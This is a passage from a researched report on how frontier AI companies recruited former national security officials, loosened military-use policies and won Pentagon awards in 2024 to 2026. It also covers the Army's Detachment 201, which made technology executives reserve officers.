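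OpenAI also hired ordinary lobbyists in the same months. In April 2024 it hired Matt Rimkunas, a former aide to the Republican senator Lindsey Graham, to lead its dealings with the federal government. It hired Meghan Dorn, another former Graham aide, that fall. Most of the company's better-known recruits had served Democratic presidents, and these two gave it Republican connections before the November election.

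### Selling to the military

OpenAI's technology reached classified networks before the company had a large Pentagon contract of its own. In August 2024 Microsoft and Palantir agreed to offer AI services centered on OpenAI's GPT-4 model to defense and intelligence agencies in classified settings. Microsoft already had the contracts and secure data centers, so the arrangement did not depend on Mulligan's or Nakasone's contacts.

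By October the company was also looking for customers directly. Lazzaro described its new partnership with Carahsoft, a contractor that lets federal agencies buy software quickly and with little paperwork. OpenAI hoped the partnership would lead to work for the Pentagon. The same week, Dane Stuckey joined OpenAI as chief information security officer, after a decade at Palantir, where he had held the same post. Lazzaro conceded that his appointment, taken alone, might be no more than a new hire. Stuckey's job was to protect OpenAI's systems, so the Carahsoft deal is much better evidence of an interest in military sales.

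It is hard to tell how much business all this had produced by then. The Pentagon had 83 active contracts for generative AI, worth between $4 million and $60 million each. OpenAI's name was not on any of them, but the company may have supplied some of the work through other firms.

On December 4, 2024, OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership to improve the systems that protect American and allied troops from drones. It was OpenAI's first public agreement with a company that makes weapons. OpenAI's models would help operators make sense of incoming information quickly enough to respond to an attack.

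The agreement was hard to reconcile with what was left of the company's ban. In January Felix had said that nobody could use OpenAI's models to use weapons or destroy property, and a system that shoots down a drone does both. OpenAI could reply that its software only helped people recognize a threat, that the target was a machine, and that the purpose was to save soldiers' lives. Those are real differences from picking out people to kill. But Suchman had anticipated this defense, and thought it disingenuous to contribute to a fighting system and deny any part in the weapon, because the software that directs a weapon is a component of it.

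The Financial Times then reported that Anduril and Palantir were forming a larger group of technology companies to bid jointly for Pentagon contracts, with OpenAI, SpaceX and Scale AI among the likely members. A later article in Responsible Statecraft objected that firms bidding together would have less reason to compete on price. The evidence that OpenAI would join came from press reports, so it is a weaker sign of the company's intentions than its agreement with Anduril.

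In June 2025 Mulligan told a conference of military and intelligence officials in Washington about big projects with both communities, though The Washington Times (2025) noted that she gave few details. That month OpenAI won a Pentagon contract for prototypes, worth up to $200 million over two years according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). In July, after winning the contract, it hired Joseph Larson as "head of government". Larson, a former Anduril executive who had earlier been deputy chief of the Pentagon's digital and AI office, had the most direct experience of all the recruits with how the Pentagon adopts AI.

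### The Lever's case that the hiring was a sales strategy

Burke's investigation, which Jacobin also published, presents these events as a single plan by OpenAI, which was spending far more than it earned, to get money from the Pentagon by hiring insiders. The article contains the fullest public list of the hires, but Burke infers the plan from the order of events and cites no internal document or current or former employee describing such a strategy. Burke also words the main claims cautiously, writing that the policy change "could have been" a plot to fill a financial hole and that the company "appeared to" use the revolving door to win contracts.

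A financial motive is plausible, but a contract that pays at most $200 million over two years makes little difference to a company that spends billions, unless its leaders expected much larger contracts to follow. They may have expected that, but the sums available in 2024 and 2025 do not show that they did.

Burke also dates the Anduril partnership to June 2025, but the companies announced it in December 2024, while Joe Biden was still president. The wrong date makes the agreement look like part of a rush to please an administration already in office, and Burke suggests that the partnership gave Altman a chance to win over the investors around Donald Trump. Trump had won the election a month before the announcement, so Altman may have had the next administration in mind, but OpenAI had been seeking Pentagon work since well before the vote.

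The best evidence in the article that a hire led to a contract concerns Larson. When the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic were failing in early 2026, officials reportedly contacted him, and OpenAI had a new agreement within hours of the White House turning against Anthropic. If the report is right, employing someone the Pentagon knew and could call helped OpenAI win the deal. By then, OpenAI had been seeking military customers for at least sixteen months.

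## Anthropic, Meta, Google and xAI build their own ties, 2024 to 2025

Anthropic loosened its rules for government users in June 2024, five months after OpenAI dropped its ban on military use. Most of Anthropic's well-known recruits from the national security agencies joined later. Google had already employed Pentagon salespeople for years when it gave up its pledge not to build weapons. xAI won a Pentagon agreement without announcing any senior national security recruits.

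| Company | Openings to military or intelligence users | Recruits with national security backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June 2024: allows foreign intelligence analysis. November 2024: offers Claude on Palantir's classified system. March 2025: Pentagon starts using custom models. July 2025: Pentagon award. | Before June 2024: Michael Sellitto. By May 2025: Tarun Chhabra. June 2025: Richard Fontaine. August 2025: advisory council. |
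| Meta | November 2024: allows defense use of its Llama models. | Early 2025: seeks former Pentagon officials for sales work. |
| Google | December 2022: shares a Pentagon cloud contract. February 2025: drops its weapons pledge. July 2025: Pentagon award. | 2020: Josh Marcuse. 2022: Karen Dahut, from a defense contractor. |
| xAI | July 2025: Pentagon award. | No senior recruit announced before the award. |

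### Anthropic's exceptions of June 2024

Anthropic kept its general usage policy but wrote exceptions for selected government agencies. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, those agencies could use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. The company's examples were fighting human trafficking, spotting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military moves early enough for diplomats to act. Anthropic still barred the agencies from using Claude for disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, or the design or use of weapons. The terms were public by June 26, 2024, when *Claude goes to War* (2024), a post on an investors' message board, quoted them.

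This change was much narrower than OpenAI's, which had removed the whole category of military use from its list of prohibited uses. Anthropic also limited the exceptions to models at the second of its AI Safety Levels, a scale on which more dangerous models require stronger safeguards. Every model it sold at the time was at or below that level, so the condition could affect only later models.

Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed during its later dispute with the Pentagon, says the company began preparing for government customers in 2023. Anthropic had an interest in looking like a long-standing partner, but its security clearance also suggests an early start. The government did not contest that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of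 California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The clearance came before the end of February 2026, so the vetting must have begun by August 2024.

Anthropic already employed one former official, Michael Sellitto, who had been a director for cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council from 2015 to 2018 and then helped start Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. As Anthropic's head of geopolitics and security, he studied how AI affects international relations and national competitiveness, according to SCAI's *Michael Sellitto*, a biography from a conference in Singapore. He had the background to help write the exceptions, but no public source connects him to them.

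### Palantir supplies the classified network

On November 7, 2024, two days after Donald Trump's election, Anthropic and Palantir announced that American defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's data platform, running on Amazon's cloud. The suggested uses were mostly large-scale office work, such as finding patterns in data, reviewing documents and helping officials make urgent decisions. The system had the Pentagon's Impact Level 6 accreditation. Systems at that level may hold information classified up to "secret", one step below "top secret", according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

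The arrangement spared Anthropic much of the work that a new supplier might otherwise hire former officials to do. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) pointed out that companies that have already mastered the government's complicated contracting rules have an advantage when agencies want AI quickly. Palantir and Amazon were among the few companies with the accreditation. Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, spoke for the company in the announcement.

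In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called Anthropic the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the government's classified networks. Whether it was first depends on what counts as deploying, because Microsoft and Palantir had agreed three months before Anthropic's deal to offer OpenAI's GPT-4 to agencies in classified settings, and Anthropic also reached those users through partners.

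### Custom models and looser limits

In early 2025 Anthropic put Thiyagu Ramasamy in charge of its public-sector work. He came from Amazon's cloud business, where he had worked on AI for government customers.

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models built only for national security customers, in March 2025, but Anthropic did not announce them until June. Ordinary Claude models may refuse to handle classified material. The Claude Gov models "refuse less", according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). The company had also improved their understanding of intelligence documents, foreign languages and cybersecurity data. A source told Nextgov/FCW that the models could run in top secret settings (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

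Anthropic had little ability to check how the Pentagon used its models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov's monitoring system recorded a risk score for each request, but that Anthropic could not read the scores and the system could not intervene. The usage policy was therefore "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical way to enforce.

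The policy had also loosened. The exceptions of June 2024 covered only analysis, but by January 2026 the version for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare remained throughout and became the subject of the 2026 dispute. The court did not date this change in the policy, so it could have come before or after Anthropic's most prominent recruit from the White House joined.

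### Tarun Chhabra changes sides of the table

That recruit was Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council. According to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, his job from 2021 to 2025 covered competition with China and cooperation with allies on AI and semiconductors. He led the development of American export control policy. Earlier he had written speeches for a secretary of defense and worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank where an OpenAI director and an Anthropic trustee had also worked.

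Chhabra became Anthropic's head of national security policy between January and May 2025. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*, a partisan and jokey item, implies that he arrived after another former Biden official who joined in March. If that is right, the Pentagon was probably using Claude Gov before he started. Even if he started in January, he came months after the agreement with Palantir.

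Chhabra may have helped AI companies more while he was in government. In July 2025, at a public discussion transcribed in Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025), OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan credited him and other former officials with groundwork for the use of AI in national security. Chhabra recalled that a Biden memorandum had ordered agencies to adopt frontier AI, although only through pilot projects. The memorandum did not specifically favor Anthropic, since its competitors could also sell to the agencies, though an official who promotes a technology and then joins one of its suppliers does fit the usual picture of the revolving door.

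By then, ties to Joe Biden's White House could also hurt a company. According to one person cited in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025), Trump White House officials complained in May 2025 about Anthropic's hiring of Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, another Biden official. They were also unhappy that Anthropic was lobbying against a ban on state AI laws and that one of its advisers, the former Biden official Ben Buchanan, opposed a deal to send advanced chips to the Gulf states.

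Anthropic came close to hiring a Republican as its top government relations officer that June. It then called off the appointment and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration, The Information reported. This suggests that Anthropic was not choosing recruits purely to please its customer. The Pentagon still made its award to Anthropic the following month, so White House irritation did not yet decide what the military bought.

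### Richard Fontaine and the trust

Richard Fontaine has more indirect power as a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors who vote on the company's decisions. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it said the trustees choose new trustees in consultation with the company. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He had previously worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, and had spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the Pentagon.

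The appointment came within days of the announcement of Claude Gov in June 2025. Island's *Anthropic fortifies its trust board with new appointee* (2025) treated the two as parts of one strategy. They may have been, but Jason Matheny, a former intelligence official, had served on the trust before Anthropic had any defense business.

In August, Fontaine also joined Anthropic's new advisory council, which exists partly to deepen the company's partnerships with government. He had no financial stake in Anthropic, but he was now helping it with government work whose risks he might have to weigh when choosing directors.

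### The advisory council of August 2025

Anthropic announced the council on August 27. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* lists the council's eleven members. Two were former senators: Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican who had sat on the intelligence committee, and Jon Tester, a Montana Democrat who had chaired the subcommittee that writes the defense budget. Another member, Patrick Shanahan, had been acting secretary of defense in Trump's first term, after three decades at Boeing.

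David Cohen had been deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber had been cybersecurity director at the NSA and executive director of Cyber Command. Christopher Fonzone had been the top lawyer for the director of national intelligence, and later ran the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby had headed the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, Gordon-Hagerty under Trump and Hruby under Biden. Josh Hodges had advised the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, on national security, and Mike Kuiken had done the same for the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. Fontaine was the eleventh.

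The council is only advisory. Anthropic did not say the council could approve a contract, change the usage policy or block a model's release.

Its membership shows which agencies Anthropic wanted to understand. The two former nuclear officials had experience relevant to an existing customer, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the government's nuclear weapons laboratories, which had agreed in July to offer Claude to more than 10,000 staff. The members were also much more evenly split between the parties than the former White House staff whose hiring had annoyed Trump's officials.

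The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the council as an attempt to lock in government business and gain better access to scarce computer chips. The claim about government business is close to Anthropic's own description, but the claim about chips is speculation, since Anthropic got most of its computing power from Amazon and Google, and none of the council's announced tasks concerned chips.

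Several members had other roles in the same fields. Shanahan was a director of Leidos, a large defense contractor, and Blunt was a director of Nightwing, a cybersecurity company. Hodges and Kuiken sat on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. USCC's *Tarun Chhabra* (2026), a biography for first-time witnesses, indicates that Chhabra was due to testify before the commission the following February. If Hodges and Kuiken still held their seats, two of the people questioning him would also have been advisers to his employer.

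### Meta opens Llama

Meta was unusual in letting anyone download its Llama models for free and run them on their own computers, so its ban on military and espionage uses depended on users obeying the license. In early November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older version of Llama. Meta called that use unauthorized but had no practical way to prevent it.

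On November 4 Meta said that American defense and national security agencies could use Llama, as could their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI. Foreign armies could already use the model without Meta's permission, which was a reason to let lawful American users do the same regardless of how much Meta expected to earn from the Pentagon. The immediate income was likely to be small because Llama was free.

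According to Forbes, Meta was looking in early 2025 for former Pentagon officials to help sell its AI and virtual reality products to the government. In May it announced a partnership with Anduril to develop headsets for soldiers. Meta can earn money directly from such hardware, which may explain why it wanted people who knew how the Pentagon buys things. Meta did not receive any of the Pentagon's AI awards that summer.

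### Google drops a pledge it had already worked around

Google promised in 2018 not to work on weapons or on surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity. In 2020 it hired Josh Marcuse, who had run the staff of the Defense Innovation Board while Eric Schmidt chaired it. In 2022 it set up a subsidiary, Google Public Sector, under Karen Dahut, a longtime executive at the defense contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. That December the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud computing work worth up to $9 billion.

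Google deleted the weapons pledge on February 4, 2025. In an accompanying post, Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and companies and governments that share their values should work together. Vanessa Moran, who quit Google that August, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the company's turn toward military work had left her "despondent".

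Google therefore had an experienced government sales staff at least two years before it removed the pledge. Marcuse and Dahut had plenty to sell while the pledge was in force, because the Pentagon needs cloud storage and office software regardless of a supplier's policy on weapons. Their presence shows that Google wanted military customers by 2022, but it is much weaker evidence about who wanted the pledge removed.

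### xAI gets an award without the recruits

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. By July 2025, the company had not announced any former general, spy chief or senior Pentagon official as a director or adviser, and Tom's Hardware noted that xAI had nothing like Anthropic's council. Lower-ranking staff may have had military experience, but xAI did not advertise a recruiting drive like OpenAI's.

xAI had Musk, whose rocket company, SpaceX, already launched military satellites. He had also worked in the White House until the end of May 2025, leading the administration's cost-cutting effort. Glenn Parham, who worked on generative AI in the Pentagon's AI office until that March, told NBC News that nobody there had discussed xAI with him before he left. The company's late addition raised suspicions of favoritism, but Musk had quarreled publicly with Trump in early June, a month before the award, so presidential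 favor does not easily explain it.

For established defense suppliers, hiring former officials did not mark a change of direction. Palantir, which had sold to national security agencies since 2008, hired Mike Gallagher in August 2024 to lead its defense business, soon after he left Congress, where he had chaired the House committee on China. Scale AI had recruited Michael Kratsios in 2021, after he served as the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering. Such appointments are routine for companies that already earn part of their revenue from government contracts.

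### Four awards with a ceiling of $200 million each

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made its award to OpenAI in June 2025 and gave similar ones to Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, so the four companies could receive up to $800 million. Press reports often called these "$200 million contracts", which suggests that the money was already committed.

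The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, about one percent of the award's ceiling, according to its notice of the award. No initial figure is public for the other three awards. Anthropic gave only the ceiling when it announced its award, a two-year agreement to build prototypes. All four awards were "other transactions", the flexible agreements that Schmidt had promoted, which are hard for outsiders to track. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Pentagon sends Congress a yearly list of these agreements but does not publish it, and the agreements do not appear in the main public database of federal spending.

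The Pentagon can move a successful prototype into production without another competition, under a change Congress made in the 2016 defense budget law. A company that receives $2 million to experiment may therefore be well placed for a much larger order. The awards also required little change to the companies' existing business, since all four were to supply versions of technology they already sold.

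Three days after the July awards, Mulligan and Chhabra described what the Pentagon had asked for. Mulligan said the military normally works out its requirements in private and then tells industry what to build, but this time officials did not know what they needed from AI, and the companies had "a better insight into what it should be doing". Chhabra agreed that the first stage mostly required the companies to lend their time and expertise.

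Both worked for companies that had just won the awards, so they had reason to praise the method. Their description still suggests that former officials remain useful after a contract is signed. If the military and a company write the requirements together, an employee who understands both can influence what the military decides it needs. Chhabra then mentioned the Army's new detachment for technologists as another way for the Pentagon to get such help.

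## The Army makes technology executives reserve officers, 2025 to 2026

The Army Reserve's Detachment 201 was five weeks old when Tarun Chhabra mentioned it. On June 13, 2025, the day before the Army's 250th birthday, its chief of staff, General Randy George, swore in four technology executives at a base in Virginia. They became lieutenant colonels in the detachment and kept their civilian jobs. The detachment's number comes from web programming, where a server returns the code 201 after it creates something new.

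### Who planned it and who joined

The Pentagon was working on the idea in October 2024, under President Joe Biden. Brynt Parmeter, the department's first chief talent management officer, was in charge. He had been an Army officer and then a personnel executive at Walmart, according to DefenseScoop's *Brynt Parmeter, former Walmart exec, tapped to be DOD’s first-ever Chief Talent*. Parmeter wanted chief technology officers and similarly senior people to take high-ranking reserve posts. The military would call them in occasionally for short projects in fields such as cybersecurity and data analysis. He called the result a "people industrial base". OODA Loop's *Wanted Weekend Warriors in Tech* notes that doctors and lawyers already served in this way, and that the Marines and some states recruited civilians with cybersecurity skills. The plan was new in that it would put technology professionals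 from private companies in uniform and pay them as reservists.

Parmeter had not yet settled which service the executives would join or what positions they would hold. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, said he would be "first in line to join", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Either Parmeter, who ran the planning, or Sankar, who volunteered early, may have had the idea first. The plan began before the second Trump administration and the Pentagon's AI awards of 2025.

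Sankar had been arguing for a different kind of military for some time. In his 2024 treatise, *The Defense Reformation*, he argued that the United States was in an "undeclared emergency" because its defense industry had stagnated without a rival great power to compete with. He wanted more competition among suppliers, which would also benefit Palantir, a relative newcomer. On the day of the ceremony, he gave a more personal reason in *I'm the CTO of Palantir*. He wrote that his father had grown up in a mud hut in India, that America had given the family a life, and that technologists like him now needed to give something back.

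The other three had spent most of their careers on consumer products or research. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, joined the company in 2006, helped create Facebook's News Feed and came to lead its work on virtual reality and AI. Desmarais's *US Army recruits tech execs* reports that Bosworth told CNBC his decision to serve was separate from Meta's defense deals. Kevin Weil was OpenAI's chief product officer and had run product teams at Twitter and Instagram. Bob McGrew had been OpenAI's chief research officer until the autumn of 2024, and had worked at Palantir before that. By the time he took the oath, he was advising Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

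A year later the U.S. Army (2026) listed Sankar, Bosworth and McGrew in the same jobs but described Weil as OpenAI's former chief product officer. That left Bosworth as the only one of the four whom the Army presented as a current executive of a frontier AI company. The unit therefore had weaker ties to these companies than the first headlines about OpenAI and Meta suggested, and those ties depended on individual officers, who could change employers and keep their commissions.

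### How experience becomes rank

Most officers need more than a decade to reach lieutenant colonel. The four executives entered at that rank because federal law lets the military credit new officers with years of service they did not perform. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* calls this "constructive service". For example, someone who joins in a profession that requires an advanced degree receives a year of credit for each year of the necessary study.

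A technology executive qualifies under a broader provision for "special training or experience" in a particular field. The secretary of the Army must designate the field, and the experience must relate directly to the military's operational needs. The Army then sets a starting grade from the total years credited, under the secretary of defense's regulations.

Congress made this much easier in 2018. Until then, the services could give credit for special experience only "in unusual cases". Total credit was normally capped at the amount needed for a major, the rank just below lieutenant colonel, although the secretary of a service could make individual exceptions. In December 2017 Congress added a separate allowance for people with experience in cyberspace. In August 2018, as part of the annual defense law for fiscal 2019, it replaced that allowance with the present rule, which can cover any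 field, and raised the ceiling to colonel. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defense, describes the purpose as attracting people skilled in AI, cybersecurity, robotics and data science. Under the direct commission program it built on this rule, the Army can appoint officers at any rank from second lieutenant to colonel.

The Army could thus have made the executives colonels, but the Senate would have had to approve each of them. Under another section of the U.S. Code, the president alone can appoint reserve officers only up to lieutenant colonel, the rank the executives received. A confirmation vote might have given senators a chance to question Sankar about Palantir's contracts or Weil about OpenAI's plans.

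Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, offered a different explanation for the rank. He said the executives had the education, talent and expertise to start higher than lieutenant, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). But Task & Purpose's *Army bringing in big tech executives as lieutenant colonels* noted that most direct commission officers start as captains or majors, and Miller's reasoning does not explain why the executives should start above those ranks.

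The credited years determine only an officer's first grade, seniority within that grade and eligibility for promotion. The appointment has no fixed end, but the officer holds it "during the pleasure of the President", who can therefore take it away.

### Training, hours, pay and discipline

The first four had up to two weeks of training, some of it online and the rest at Fort Benning in Georgia. It covered fitness, marksmanship, customs and courtesies, rank structure and how to wear the uniform. Army officials first told Task & Purpose that the executives would also attend the six-week Direct Commissioning Course and take the Army's fitness test. They did neither, and the outlet published a correction three days after the ceremony.

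The Army has described stricter terms for the three executives who joined in June 2026. Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard, an Army spokesman, told Task & Purpose that they must pass a fitness test every year, qualify with weapons, and train in medical care and in protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*, 2026). They take the Direct Commissioning Course partly by computer and partly at Fort Benning. Kelsey Baker wrote that same month, in *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* (2026), that members of the detachment, unlike military doctors and chaplains, do not go through a version of boot camp. Both accounts can be true if the hybrid course is much lighter than the full six-week course.

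Each of the newer officers signed an eight-year reserve contract and owes at least 112 hours of service a year, or fourteen eight-hour days. That minimum adds up to about 22 weeks of full-time work over the eight years. Eric Schmidt's commission had proposed at least 38 days a year for its civilian digital corps. Members can serve remotely. They are formally Individual Mobilization Augmentees, reservists whom the Army assigns individually to organizations that need a particular skill, so they do not drill on weekends with a reserve unit.

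Pay is very unlikely to have attracted any of them. A part-time lieutenant colonel with no previous service would earn roughly $10,000 a year, depending on the number of days worked, according to Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). Sankar, who had sold about $368 million of Palantir stock the year before, promised to give his Army pay to a charity for soldiers and their families.

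In principle the Army can send them to war. Miller called them "deployable assets" who might "get shot at". In 2024 Parmeter had said that executives in the program would probably not go to the front line and that nobody was telling them to "pick up a rifle". Parmeter's description is more realistic. Reserve officers are subject to orders, but a general would have little reason to put an adviser who serves two weeks a year near the fighting when they could talk by video.

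Military courts can try them too, within limits. The U.S. Army's *Military Justice* (2016), the regulation on courts-martial and lesser punishments, applies to the Army Reserve. Another edition, the U.S. Army's *AR 27-10*, addresses jurisdiction over reservists "when in Federal service". An executive who disobeyed a lawful order while on duty could presumably face a court-martial. Off duty, he answers mainly to his employer and the civilian courts. If he serves from his own office, whether a military court can try him may depend on which hours he has logged as Army time.

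### What the first four have done

The Army recruited the executives for their talent before it had worked out their jobs in any detail, and was building the jobs around them. Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’* (2025) quotes Colonel Dave Butler, the spokesman for the chief of staff, as saying they would help with "broader conceptual things like talent management", meaning how the Army finds and trains people with technical skills. He did not expect their work to center on major purchases or on weapons programs with their own budget lines. Later that month, Military.com found that the Army still had not said exactly what each of them would do.

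A year later the Army said the first group had "provided strategic counsel" and that their work had "influenced" the analysis of data on munitions supply chains, investment in the "organic industrial base" (military-owned arsenals, depots and ammunition plants), and early strategies for autonomous systems and for defense against drones. These were pressing problems, since the war in Iran had strained American stocks of munitions. When DefenseScoop asked what the officers had done, a spokesman repeated the list.

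Miller had given somewhat more detail in a January 2026 interview. He said the executives had spent time in uniform with units to learn how they worked. They had then helped the Army plan how to place software developers in fighting units such as the 4th Infantry Division, which the Army uses to try out new technology. He said they had also helped identify the supply chains that delay production of critical munitions, and worked on adapting methods from self-driving cars to flying and seagoing robots.

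The plan to place developers in units is the most concrete of these claims, and it resembles a Palantir practice. Sankar says he introduced the "forward deployed engineer" there, a software engineer who works alongside the customer instead of at headquarters. McGrew also used to work at Palantir. The executives may well have brought the practice to the Army, but Miller did not say which of them worked on the plan, and the Army could have thought of it without them.

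The reports differ on how much the executives contributed. The Army's announcement said they had influenced the analysis of munitions data, while Task & Purpose wrote that they had helped build the tools for it. The Army's weaker claim is safer, because the Army has not named a tool that the executives made, a decision that changed on their advice, or a saving in time or money. An outsider could check whether developers are now working in the 4th Infantry Division, but that would not show what the reservists added to the work of the soldiers, civil servants and contractors already dealing with the same problem.

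The short hours also make a large contribution seem unlikely. Four members together owe the Army at least 448 hours a year, about what one full-time employee works in eleven weeks. They may have served longer, but 448 hours spread over munitions, factories, robots, drones and personnel is enough time to give advice, not to build very much. Howard's description supports this. He told Kelsey Baker that members take part in "advisory and brainstorming sessions" with senior leaders and also advise teams that are changing technical systems.

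Ethics rules keep some members from working on what they know best. Miller said Sankar, the technology chief of a large AI supplier, could not deal with any AI program as a reservist, so he has been helping the Army with talent management. The War Production Board accepted a similar loss of expertise in 1942, when it barred businessmen from heading the branches for their old industries.

### The dispute over the uniform and the rank

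The Pentagon could already get advice from technology executives without making them officers. Military Times' *Tech execs enlist in Army Reserve for new innovation detachment* (2025) pointed out that the Pentagon had used civilian scientists in World War II and, more recently, civilian panels such as the Defense Innovation Board. The Army therefore has to show that making the executives officers adds something.

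Miller gave two reasons when DefenseScoop asked him why civilians could not do the job. He said the executives wanted to serve in uniform, and that units respond differently to someone "wearing the cloth of our nation" who will get dirty with them. The second reason is plausible, because a sergeant may tell a fellow soldier about a broken system more frankly than he would tell a visitor from a software company. But this only helps when the executives are with a unit, and much of their service is talking to generals or working remotely.

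Butler said the Army had done this "over and over" when the country needed talent, but was now acting before a war instead of during one. He slightly overstated the difference, since David Sarnoff of RCA had received his reserve commission in peacetime, but his point is serious. Katherine Kuzminski, who studies military personnel at the Center for a New American Security, told Military.com that a war in the Pacific would require more people like the four executives. She thought the Army should also look to delivery companies such as UPS and FedEx for help supplying troops under attack.

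That is a better argument for commissions than the one about face paint. A civilian adviser can quit when a war starts, but a reservist under contract cannot leave as easily, and the Army can give him orders. If the main purpose is to meet wartime needs, though, it is odd to start with a handful of senior executives, because an army at war would probably have more use for several hundred engineers.

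Reserve service gives the executives access to Army leaders. A lieutenant colonel normally commands a battalion of 300 to 1,000 soldiers, but in the Pentagon that is often the lowest rank an officer needs to attend meetings. The rank confers little authority there, and the chief technology officer of Meta or Palantir probably has more influence than a reservist does. Military.com made a similar comparison, but added that service would bring regular contact with Army leaders and more chances to make connections. A national security adviser in Congress was uneasy when it wasn't obvious "what rich guys get out of something".

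Other critics object that the executives did not earn the rank. A writer in the Miami Herald who had joined the Army as a lawyer by direct commission recalled that the doctors on the same course became captains, the chaplains first lieutenants and the nurses second lieutenants. The writer was unhappy that the executives had started as lieutenant colonels. Doctors have also spent years acquiring a skill the Army badly needs, so expertise alone does not explain why the executives started two ranks above them.

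Supporters can answer that the executives bring experience of running large organizations as well as technical skill. Weil says he helped Twitter grow from 40 people to 4,000, several times the size of a battalion. But soldiers also take an officer's rank as a sign that its holder has learned to look after troops and give orders in danger, which no technology company teaches. The Army has avoided the worst form of this problem by using the executives as advisers, who are unlikely to command a traditional formation.

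It is unclear whether the appointments have hurt morale. Military.com spoke to nearly two dozen Army and Pentagon officials, congressional aides and defense analysts in June 2025 and found strong support for putting technology experts in uniform. Nearly all of them criticized how the Army had introduced the program, but their main worry was that companies might gain an unfair advantage. One angry former officer and a set of mostly anonymous interviews are weak evidence of morale across the Army. A survey of majors waiting for promotion would be stronger evidence.

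### The second cohort and a faster way in

On June 10, 2026, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, who would join OpenAI that November, swore in three more lieutenant colonels. Dane Knecht was chief technology officer of Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors. Sam Pullara was a managing director and the chief technology officer of Sutter Hill Ventures, a Palo Alto investment firm. Serkan Piantino had helped found Facebook's AI research laboratory and later been a vice president at Reddit.

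None of the three came from a current job at a frontier AI company. The unit had grown to seven members in a year, drawn from a fairly broad range of the technology business. The Army had posted a form for interested executives soon after the first ceremony, but DefenseScoop's *Army recruits officers from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir* noted at the time that the Army gave no target for the detachment's size or growth rate.

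Candidates need at least ten years of experience, a career at or near the top of a company, and a record of helping startups grow into larger businesses. These criteria favor managers over specialists. Pullara said the Army needed leaders who could judge the design of a technical system and advise a general on the same day. An outstanding engineer with no leadership experience would not fit that description, even though a unit might need one to fix its software.

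The new officers joined the Army's cyber field. They had no projects yet in mid-June, because lawyers were still reviewing their financial disclosures.

By then the Army had also sped up direct commissions in general. It said that a simpler central application process had cut the wait from more than eighteen months to about six. The first four executives took the oath only eight months after the Pentagon's plan became public, so they cannot have waited eighteen months unless they applied well before the announcement. The faster process may therefore matter most to less prominent applicants. The Army now invites people with three to five years in technology jobs to join as lieutenants and captains, and wants them to work on subjects such as AI, robotics and networks in operational units or on commanders' staffs. This junior route largely avoids the complaint about rank and puts people who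 still write code closer to the soldiers who would use it.

Some of the skills the Army wants are already in its reserve. GovCIO's *Pentagon’s $200M AI Contracts Signal Broader Effort to Transform Talent* describes GigEagle, a Pentagon system that uses AI to match reservists and other staff to short assignments that fit their skills. One official told GovCIO that much of the service's technical work was "gig work" and that there was too little of it to employ specialists full time. A software engineer who joined the reserve years ago and was promoted in the usual way could do this work without any dispute over how he got his rank.

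### The Navy Innovation Unit

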